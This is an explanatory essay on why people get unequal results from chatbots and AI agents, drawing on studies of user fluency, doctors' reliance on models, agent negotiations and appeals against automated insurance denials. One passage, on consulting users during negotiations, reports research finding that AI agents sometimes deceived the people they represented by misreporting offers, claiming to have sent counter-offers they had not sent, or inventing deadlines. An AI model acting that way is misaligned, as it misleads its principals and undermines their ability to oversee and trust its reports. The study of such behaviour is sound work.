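Anyone can type a similar instruction, such as "ask me questions before you give advice", but it helps only people who know that a chatbot can interview them. The tenant with the missing deposit would have needed to know that first. Developers could make chatbots ask about the user's situation by default when they get a health question. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people valued a model that did this, even if the answer came several messages later.

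### Doctors using models

Doctors also fail to get some correct answers from models, even though they know which symptoms matter and can judge a diagnosis. They do gain more from models than the public did in the Oxford trial.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions first on their own and then with a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time, so doctors did not adopt more than a third of the useful corrections. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time.

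The doctors relied heavily on the sources that the model cited. When at least one source seemed to support the model's answer, they accepted 77% of its useful corrections, compared with 34% when none did. But when the model was wrong, they kept their own correct answer only 35% of the time if a source seemed to support the model, compared with 92% if none did. The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways too. Still, the pattern suggests that showing sources makes people more willing to believe a model without making them much better at telling when it is wrong.

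Randomised trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. A year later, the same group found that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer over them. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with their usual resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the two later trials.

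## Who has the skill to use AI well, and whether the gaps are closing

Doctors get more out of a model than patients do, partly because they know medicine. But some people also seem better at using AI whatever the subject. This ability is elicitation skill, which some researchers call AI fluency. If it is unevenly spread and hard to acquire, people who use the same chatbot will keep getting unequal results.

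### Failures that users do not notice

The tenant who asked about a carpet stain, and never learned that her landlord had broken the deposit rules, might well have thanked the chatbot and left. Her conversation would then be an invisible failure, meaning that the chatbot missed what she needed and she showed no sign of noticing. If she had replied "that doesn't help, he never gave me any paperwork", the failure would have been visible, and the chatbot could have tried again.

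Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked for both kinds of failure in English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations anonymously. Potts and Sudhof sampled 1,000 conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025 and had language models label almost all of them (26,958). One model rated the user's fluency on a four-level scale, based on behaviour such as refining a request over several messages or passively accepting a reply. Three models then checked for signs of problems, and one of them made the final decision on whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible.

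The main results leave out two large batches of near-identical conversations, which reduces the sample to 20,969. The most fluent users had a failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But 85.6% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent. The table shows these results as rounded counts per 100 conversations in each group.

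| Out of 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 76 | 36 |
| Visible failure only | 3 | 38 |
| Visible and invisible failures | 1 | 12 |
| Invisible failure only | 21 | 14 |

Fluent users fail more often partly because they try harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. A request to rewrite a business plan for a different market is more likely to go wrong than a request for a synonym.

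Fluent users also leave more evidence of failure, because an objection to a bad reply helps a labelling model detect the failure. The model may miss a wrong answer that the user accepts without comment, so the least fluent users' true failure rate is probably higher than 24%.

Potts and Sudhof found that more fluent users succeeded more often in conversations of the same complexity and length, but the effect was modest. They estimate that if one of the least fluent users had a 70% chance of getting through a conversation without a failure, one of the most fluent would have a chance of about 77%. Making the task one point more complex would lower the 70% to about 58%. Comparing conversations of equal length is debatable, because fluent users may succeed partly by continuing where others would have given up.

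The most fluent users also miss problems. Of every 100 conversations they had, 14 contained only invisible failures, compared with 21 for the least fluent users, a much smaller gap than the one between 22% and 86%. If conversations with both visible and invisible failures are included, the most fluent users had slightly more conversations with invisible failures, 26 compared with 21. They differ from the least fluent users in how often they noticed at least one problem, which was in about half of their conversations, compared with three or four in 100.

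All of these figures depend on labels that models made from transcripts, and nobody asked the users what they thought. A person who stops replying may have got what they wanted, or may have spotted the mistake and gone to a search engine. The labels also overlap, because a model rates people as fluent partly for questioning replies, and questioning a reply makes a failure visible. Fluency and visible failures would therefore go together to some extent even if fluency had no effect. The study is better evidence that many conversations go wrong without any complaint than of how much fluency helps. The chatbots were also older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 mini.

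### Whether experience helps

If people learn to use AI through practice, newcomers should catch up with early adopters. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. Some of this difference came from the tasks they chose, since the gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a company. It was about 4 points when the researchers also allowed for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

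Practice could explain the remaining gap, but so could selection. People who signed up early may have been more technical to begin with, and those who got poor results may have left, leaving mostly successful users in the experienced group. The comparison adjusts for differences between tasks, but not for most differences between people. Following the same people from their first week would help separate learning from selection. Until someone does this, it seems fair to assume practice explains some of the gap, but not necessarily most of it.

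Experienced users succeed more often in Anthropic's data, while fluent users fail more often in WildChat, probably partly because the researchers define success differently. Potts and Sudhof count a conversation as successful only if they find no sign of failure anywhere in it, whereas Anthropic asks Claude whether the conversation succeeded overall. If a user corrects two mistakes and ends up with a working spreadsheet, the conversation is a failure by Potts and Sudhof's definition but a success by Anthropic's.

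For an earlier edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. The averages for prompts and replies rose together closely, with a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across the 50 US states, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that Claude can give highly sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when people write sophisticated prompts.

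The figures do not show that less educated people get worse answers, though they could mean that. They are averages for whole countries and states, and such averages usually correlate more strongly than figures for individuals. They also depend on what people ask about. Software requests and their replies both needed about 13.8 years of education, while everyday personal requests needed 9.1 years and their replies 9.4. An easy-to-read reply can also be the better one, as when a parent asks in plain words how to bring down a child's fever.

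In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported a correlation of 0.87 across conversations between the education levels of prompts and replies. Replies were about one year of education above the prompts on average. The gap was widest, at 2.6 years, when people asked for images and graphics, and close to zero for blog posts and academic papers, so Claude does not simply copy the user's level. To find out whether simply worded prompts get less accurate or less complete answers, researchers would have to word the same question in different ways and compare the content of the replies.

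### Income, education, gender and age

People from different social groups write to chatbots differently. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people from a range of socioeconomic backgrounds and collected 6,482 of their prompts. People of higher status wrote more concise and abstract prompts, while those of lower status more often treated the chatbot like a person, for example by writing "hello" and "thank you".

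Such differences could deepen the digital divide, as the researchers warn, but they compared prompts and not how much the replies helped people. Concrete language may even be an advantage. "My boiler is making a banging noise and the pressure is at 3" will probably get a more useful reply than "common boiler faults".

Education also matters for how people phrase requests. For *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), Xue, Oh and colleagues asked 937 US adults to learn about a topic, such as vaccines or highway repairs, by talking to ChatGPT for at least five turns. They looked for eight strategies that OpenAI recommends, including giving context, asking for sources and telling the model to play a role. Only 179 people used any of them, which is 19.1% of all participants, or 24% of the 747 whose conversations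 the researchers could analyse.

More educated people and people who leaned towards the Democratic Party used more of these strategies. Women were less likely than men to make requests about content, such as asking for sources, and older people were less likely to supply extra information. People who already knew more about the topic used fewer strategies, so a plain question is not always a sign of low skill.

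Xue and colleagues did not test whether the strategies led to more accurate answers. They suggest that people may not need advanced prompting to look things up, because ChatGPT can usually infer what they want. This is likely to be true of a question about highway repairs, but less likely for a medical problem or a legal dispute, where the answer depends on details only the user knows.

There is little sign that differences in how men and women word their prompts lead to worse results. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) collected programming prompts from 15 men and 13 women. The women wrote more indirectly, with phrases such as "can you". In a separate experiment, 59 people solved the same programming tasks with an AI system of their choice, and the men's and women's code passed tests at similar rates. The study was a small pilot and could have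 missed a moderate difference.

Women who use Claude may have some of the habits that Potts and Sudhof associate with fluency. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, women handed over whole tasks less often than men in similar jobs and worked with Claude more iteratively. But women made up only 12% of the roughly 9,700 respondents in the linked sample, and those who use Claude often enough to be included may not be typical. Other studies cited by Janzen and colleagues found that female students used ChatGPT less than male students and were less confident about writing prompts. The larger gap between women and men may therefore be in who uses AI at all.

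There is even less evidence on age. Older participants in the ChatGPT study gave less context, but none of these studies measured whether older people get worse answers. Overall, the evidence for differences in how groups write is much clearer than the evidence for differences in what they gain.

### When AI helps weaker performers

Some economists expect AI to narrow gaps between people, because it gives beginners some of what experts know. The best-known evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

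These agents needed hardly any skill at getting useful answers from the AI. The assistant read the customer's messages and suggested a reply, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The customer had already described the problem, so the agent did not have to work out what to ask the assistant. The assistant had also learned from past conversations which replies worked, and could pass on the best agents' methods to new agents.

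Weaker performers can also gain more when they write their own prompts. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks such as inventing and marketing a new shoe. With GPT-4, the quality of work rose by 43% among consultants who had scored below average beforehand and by 17% among those who had scored above average. But all the consultants were highly educated, and the written assignment already contained most of the information GPT-4 needed.

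*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result from an experiment in Kenya, which randomly gave some small-business owners access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The assistant had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did just over 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

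Successful and struggling owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, so better prompts do not seem to explain the gap between them. They differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out. For example, if the assistant suggests that a café owner lower prices, advertise and open earlier, an owner who knows what each meal costs to make can see that lower prices would lose money. An owner without that knowledge may lower prices because it is the easiest suggestion to try.

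Skill at a job therefore differs from elicitation skill. A new support agent has little job skill, but does not need elicitation skill if the software supplies the reply. An experienced accountant who has never opened a chatbot may have no elicitation skill. The Kenyan owners were about equally good at getting advice from the assistant, but some were better than others at judging it.

Knowledge of the subject also matters in programming, where AI agents now do most of the detailed work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, so an accountant who could not program but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert. A session was a verified success if Claude judged that the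 user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as code passing its tests.

| User's understanding of the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The figures allow for differences in the type and value of the work. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be nearly as useful as deep expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices were also more likely to abandon it without any code written (19%, compared with 5–7% of everyone else).

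A background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Both groups improved over the seven months, but the gap stayed the same. Like the fluency labels, the expertise ratings may partly reflect how well the session was going, because Claude based them in part on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

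Together, these studies suggest that AI is most likely to help weaker performers catch up when the task is narrow and the system already has the facts. It is more likely to widen gaps when people have to decide what the problem is and which advice to follow. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about a debt or a dismissal is usually in a position more like that of the Kenyan owners than the support agents.

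### Whether better models make the skill unnecessary

Developers could make elicitation skill less important by building models that need less guidance. An experiment with image generators that are now several generations old shows why a better model does not automatically do this. In *As Generative Models Improve, We Must Adapt Our Prompts*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) showed 1,893 people a picture and gave them ten attempts to write a prompt that would reproduce it. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model that rewrote the person's prompts.

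People using DALL-E 3 matched the target picture more closely than people using the older model. When the researchers ran prompts written for the older model through DALL-E 3, they got about half of the improvement. The other half came from people changing how they wrote, because DALL-E 3 could use more detail. Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, presumably because the rewriter had no access to the target picture and added things that were not in it.

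Current systems are much better at working out what people want, and a badly worded request probably hurts the results much less than it did then. But even a much better model cannot use details that nobody has given it.

Ordinary users already seem to rely on chatbots to infer more of what they want. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to make public. Among prompts asking for a task, the share that explicitly named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Someone who might once have written "translate this to English" might now write "to English" or just paste in the text.

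Part of the drop occurs because later messages can refer back to earlier ones. Among opening messages alone, the share that named the action fell less, from 67.6% to 55.4%. The number of people using ChatGPT also grew enormously between the two years, so the change may reflect new users as much as new habits. The study found that people now leave more unsaid, but it measured only their wording, so it doesn't show whether they get good results by doing so.

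Šekrst and Karlić also looked at a small sample from an online forum where enthusiasts discuss prompting, and found the opposite trend, towards more explicit prompts. If this holds up in a larger sample, casual users and enthusiasts are diverging in how they write prompts. Whether their results also diverge depends on the task. The prompt "to English" is enough to translate a paragraph, but a detailed description of the goal is probably still worth the effort when setting up an agent to run for several hours.

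Some parts of the skill, such as knowing to tell the model to act as an expert, are likely to matter less as models improve. Knowing which facts to mention will matter less only if the model asks for them. People also have to judge the answer, and in the Oxford medical trial, many missed the right answer even after the model had given it. Judging answers may become harder, because a model that is usually right gives people less practice at noticing when it is wrong.

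### Teaching people to use AI

If elicitation skill matters, teaching it is an obvious remedy. Potts and Sudhof recommend that educators encourage people to question replies and refine their requests. Their data cannot show that this would work, because people who question a chatbot on their own initiative may differ in other ways from people who do it after a lesson.

The experiment with consultants did test training, by giving some of those who used GPT-4 a short introduction to writing prompts. On the tasks that suited GPT-4, the quality of their work rose by 42.5%, compared with 38% for GPT-4 users who didn't get the introduction. But the researchers also designed a business problem on which GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of consultants solved it without AI, 70% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the training.

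One possible reason is that the introduction made people more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The result comes from one problem and a 2023 model, so it does not show that training generally does harm. But it is a good reason to test any course on cases where the AI is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

People can also learn without a course. In the image experiment, both weaker and stronger performers adapted to the new model by trial and error within ten attempts. But unlike most chatbot users, they could compare each result with the target picture and see at once how far off it was. The tenant with the missing deposit gets no such feedback, and could use a chatbot for years without finding out which of its answers were incomplete.

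Employers may be able to narrow the gap in AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and found smaller differences in use between demographic groups where employers encouraged chatbots. Employers did not assign this encouragement at random, so it may not be what narrowed the gap, and people who use chatbots more don't necessarily use them well. Encouragement from employers also doesn't help people without a job, who may be the most likely to need help with a benefit claim.

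## Unequal results when AI agents act for people

Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate or apply for something may give instructions once and then see only the result, so any mistake in the instructions goes uncorrected until the task is done. In a chat, the person can read and correct each reply before acting on it.

Suppose a man asks an agent to sell his car "quickly, for around $9,000". He wants at least that much and needs the money within a month. The agent assumes he wants the fastest possible sale and accepts $8,800 from the first buyer, though another would have paid $10,500 the next day. He can't tell from the agent's report that he could have got more, so he may well be pleased with the sale.

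*The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, gives two reasons why an agent may not do what its principal (the person it acts for) wants. People cannot put everything they want into words, and agents misread some of what people do say. Both problems are worse when someone cares about many things. A home seller cares mostly about price and speed, but a buyer also cares about schools, commuting, layout and much else, and an agent's small mistakes about these can add up.

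### Instructions for trading a used car

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, tested how much results depend on who instructs the agent. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

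According to eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, 299 people wrote instructions for AI agents, and 304 bargained with each other directly for comparison. Each person in the first group wrote one set of instructions for a buying agent and another for a selling agent, and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting them. All the agents ran on the same model, and the people instructing them had the same goal, because their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won. eLLMo sells simulated customers and has a commercial interest in showing that instructions matter, but its figure for the effect of personal traits matches the researchers' own.

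Using agents did not reduce the differences between people. Although the agents were identical and had the same goal, their results varied slightly more than those of the human bargainers. The variance was 16.5% higher, equivalent to a standard deviation about 8% higher.

One reason may be that human bargainers often agree to an equal split. About 35% of the human deals divided the $4,000 equally, compared with 14% of the agents' deals. In the podcast interview *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas said some participants had told their agents to end with an equal split, and those agents did.

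eLLMo reports that about 73% of the variation in how agents divided the money depended on which people had written the instructions. Traits such as gender, personality and attitude to risk explained about 17%. eLLMo attributes most of the unexplained variation to "machine fluency", its term for the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal, which is elicitation skill applied to agents. This probably overstates the role of skill. Each person wrote only one set of instructions for each role, so the results can't separate skill from a lucky choice of words. To show that some people are reliably better at instructing agents, researchers would need to test the same people on several tasks.

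Women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves. When agents sold it for them, women's agents did better than men's, even though the agents had no information about who had instructed them.

### Stronger and weaker agents in an office market

The used-car agents all ran on the same model, but in practice people on free plans often get a weaker model than paying users. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how a weaker agent affects the results for the person it represents. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco offered their own belongings for sale, and each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions, and the agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

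Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four runs, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants learned which one only after answering a survey. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

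In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The averages may exaggerate the effect a little, because agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

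Weaker agents also did worse in simulated shopping. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* summarises research in which weaker buying agents paid about 2% more and weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit. One agent with a budget of $500 spent $900.

People in Project Deal did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), their deals averaged 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, the weaker model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, someone who lost out in both roles would still give an average rating of about 4.

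The survey also asked people to rank their results from all four runs, shown side by side. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This split could easily be due to chance, but a sample of 28 could also miss a moderate preference.

Some people may have noticed the difference and not cared, since a few dollars matter less than whether the agent buys something useful. One participant's agent, for example, bought him the same snowboard he already owned. People would care much more about losing 12% on a house or a salary, but they would have no parallel run to compare with. The loss would be even harder to spot than an invisible failure in a chat, because the person never sees the conversation where it happens.

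### Whether the instructions matter

Project Deal seems to contradict the used-car experiment on how much instructions matter. Some Project Deal participants asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice. Anthropic had Claude identify the aggressive instructions from the interviews, and found that these instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, how much sellers received or how much buyers paid. In the used-car experiment, Imas and colleagues found that the text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in results, while better models made little difference. The two studies differed in several ways that could explain the conflicting findings.

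| | Used-car experiment | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instructions | Participants wrote them | Claude interviewed participants |
| Goods | One car, with the same values for everyone | Over 500 personal items |
| Other possible trading partners | None during a negotiation | Dozens |
| Models | The same for all agents | Opus or Haiku at random in two runs |
| Feature of the instructions that researchers compared | The whole text | Aggressive or not |

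The studies compared different features of the instructions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Instructions can include a tone, an opening offer, a walk-away price, and what to do if the other side won't move. Aggressive sellers in Project Deal got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this difference disappeared once Anthropic controlled for their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. Because an asking price is also an instruction, controlling for it left mainly a test of tone. The result doesn't prove that asking for more works, since these sellers may have had better goods.

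The interviews may also have made people's skill less important, because Claude asked everyone about prices and preferences they might otherwise have forgotten to mention. Competition could have mattered too, since an aggressive buyer in the office market might lose an item to someone else, while the used-car agents had nobody else to trade with.

Project Deal was also too small to rule out a useful effect of tone. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, but the published figures imply a margin of error of nearly $4 either way. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as using Opus did without the study detecting it.

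Better models may have made little difference in the used-car experiment because the buying and selling agents both used them, which gave neither side much advantage. But in Project Deal, one side could have a stronger model than the other.

A larger contest suggests that tone can matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants from around the world wrote and refined prompts for agents that then bargained with each other. MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 negotiations, in which both warmth and dominance were linked to results. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. An instruction to "lowball" might therefore help by making an agent firmer and hurt by making it less friendly, with no clear effect overall.

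A better experiment would have several hundred people instruct agents for multiple purchases and sales, sometimes by writing the prompt and sometimes through an interview. Negotiations between agents are easy to repeat, so researchers could test every prompt in every combination of strong or weak model, strong or weak opponent, and with or without rival buyers. If people's results varied much less after an interview, developers could remove much of the inequality by having agents ask questions first. If the same people did well however they gave their instructions, skill would be the more likely explanation for the unequal results.

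### Consulting the person during a negotiation

An agent could also check with the person it represents before agreeing to anything. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 negotiations using eight models and seven games. In some of the negotiations, one agent could consult a simulated user, who also had to approve the deal.

The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave real answers only at the start, and there was no gain when the user only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you". Agents without a user had also received the user's preferences in writing, so a lack of that information does not explain the difference. Agents with an active user tended to make more aggressive opening offers, which probably explains part of the gain.

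Consultation also gave agents an opportunity to mislead the people they represented. In 14.3% of games with a user, the agent misled the user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer, claiming to have sent a counter-offer it had not sent, or inventing a deadline. The user could not check these claims because the messages between the agents were hidden from them. This behaviour was not associated with higher earnings, so it doesn't seem to have been a successful tactic.

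Real people might gain less than simulated users from being consulted, because they may get bored with questions or agree to a deal just to be finished. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients did better than real ones.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each of three games. An "Advisor" suggested offers, a "Coach" commented on the person's draft offers, and a "Delegate" traded on the person's behalf. On each turn, people could use the help or act alone. More participants preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), but groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the Delegate. With the Advisor and the Coach, people often changed or ignored AI suggestions that would have left the group better off.

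Differences between the games help reconcile these results. In Pan and colleagues' study, users helped most when the two sides haggled over a price or a sum of money. They made no clear difference in two games where the sides divided several goods that they valued differently, so both could gain from a good trade. Trading chips is also largely about finding such trades. The researchers had also given each chip a fixed value, so the AI could know exactly what people wanted. An agent looking for a flat doesn't have that information, so a person who overrides it will sometimes be correcting a real mistake.

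### Whether cheap agents would narrow the gap

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could create inequalities unlike those of earlier technologies. A word processor helps someone write a letter, but an agent acts in that person's place and can bargain directly against someone else's agent. People may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run, and these advantages add to one another. A company with many strong agents could gain an advantage over customers with one weak agent each. Rich people could use premium agents to get better results from health and legal systems. If public services then adapt to agents, those services could become even harder to use for people without one.

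But cheap AI agents could give ordinary people representation that only the rich can afford today. Many people buy a home about once a decade, often from sellers whose estate agents handle sales every day. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could draw on experience from millions of transactions and give every user the bargaining power of someone who trades often. Rothschild et al. (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, also expect that agents could widen economic opportunity, depending on the rules for how they communicate. Sharp and colleagues themselves recognise that falling costs could make "good enough" agents widely available.

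Differences in how well people write instructions may also become less important. In the podcast interview, Andrey Fradkin, an author of *The Coasean Singularity*, predicted that personal assistants will hand negotiations to specialist agents, whose results will depend less on how a person words a request. Imas agreed that designers could avoid the problem this way. He said the used-car experiment was evidence that the problem can arise and was not meant to forecast the whole economy.

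The optimists compare people who have a cheap agent with people who have no help, while Sharp and colleagues also compare them with people who have better agents. Someone with a cheap agent could do better than people with no help and still do worse than people with better agents. Project Deal compared only people with different agents. Nobody in it bargained for themselves, so it can't show whether people with Haiku would have done better without an agent. The chip experiment gives the optimists some support. People without AI help gained 21.6% more when others in their group delegated, because the agents proposed better trades.

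That benefit is less likely when two sides bargain over a fixed sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss. A cheap agent then protects its principal only if it can keep up with the other side's agent. But a claimant who qualifies for a benefit doesn't have to outdo anyone. Sharp and colleagues suggest that "public-good" agents could fill in forms and pursue benefits for people entitled to them, and a fairly cheap model might do this well enough. But if the agent leaves out a medical record, the claimant may not find out until the agency refuses her claim.

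## Obstacles to contesting an automated decision

When an agency refuses a disability claim because an AI agent left out a medical record, the claimant may still be able to get the error corrected. She has to learn that the agency refused her claim and why, find out how to object, and collect evidence. Her objection then has to reach someone who can change the decision, and the agency has to pay her. Contestability is the degree to which the person a decision affects can get through all of these steps.

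Many people never contest an automated decision. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a benefit to 1,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, 80 people get their benefit and the other 920 refusals stand. Deciding every appeal correctly would help only 20 more people, but getting half of the 1,000 to appeal would help 320 more, even if the success rate stayed at 80%.

### Where a challenge can fail

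Some people never learn that a system has decided against them. If a program ranks a job applicant's CV 400th, the applicant may hear nothing. Others get a reason too vague to dispute. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, paid for almost three weeks of his rehabilitation in a nursing home and then stopped, writing that more days were "not medically necessary". His estate and other patients are suing the company. They allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that an algorithm determined when his cover ended, and that staff refuse to release the algorithm's reports because they are proprietary.

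People who know about a decision may not know that they can challenge it. In a 2023 survey by the health research organisation KFF, only 40% of US consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure (KFF, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, 2026).

Evidence can be hard to get because it is often in the files of a hospital or a former employer. It may also make no difference. A physical therapist's notes described Lokken's muscles as weak, but his family say UnitedHealth did not look at the notes before it stopped paying.

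Glennette Kell, another of the patients, damaged her knee and an artery in 2023, and her doctor recommended about three months of nursing care. UnitedHealth stopped paying after about two weeks. She asked for the name of the doctor who had made the decision, but the company refused to give it.

Kell won her first appeal, but a second denial letter had arrived the day before. She lost her appeal against a later denial and paid about $10,000 herself. After her next operation, she went home without nursing care because she expected the company to refuse again. Lokken's family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for a year, and he died while his appeals were pending.

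These accounts come from one side of a lawsuit, and lawyers choose plaintiffs with strong stories. The accounts illustrate how a challenge can fail at each step, but not how often that happens.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

US health insurers have to report some of their refusals and appeals, so the figures are unusually good. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that now insure more than half of people on Medicare, the government's insurance for older and disabled people. Doctors in these plans often need the insurer's approval before they can provide expensive care. In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part.

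The table compares these plans with traditional Medicare, which the government runs, and with the plans that individuals buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 | HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer decided | Requests before treatment | Requests before treatment | Claims after treatment |
| Share refused | 7.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
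| Refusals appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% | Under 1% |
| Appeals that won, at least in part | 80.7% | 28.7% | About a third |

Insurers differ widely too. People appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health. Appeals succeeded 51% of the time at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene.

The success rate of about 80% for Medicare Advantage appeals can't be applied to all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a large bill or a doctor willing to help. Many of those who don't appeal presumably accept that the insurer was right, while others are too ill or don't know how. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, since, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied.

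The appeal figures alone hardly narrow down the error rate. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the 11.5% of refusals that were appealed, which is about 9% of all refusals. The error rate was about 9% if only those refusals were wrong, and about 98% if every refusal that was not appealed was also wrong.

A better method is to check a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for one week's refusals in June 2019 and found that 13% of the requests refused by large Medicare Advantage insurers had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but if the same share held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year.

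None of these figures measure the effect of AI. Insurers do not have to report whether software played a part in a refusal, and they were refusing care long before they used software. On HealthCare.gov, only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims concerned medical need, while 25% were administrative, such as a missing detail or a duplicate claim.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

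The algorithm in the UnitedHealth case is nH Predict, made by the company's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of about six million earlier patients, and predicts how long the patient will need care and when they can go home. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to decide coverage and bases decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

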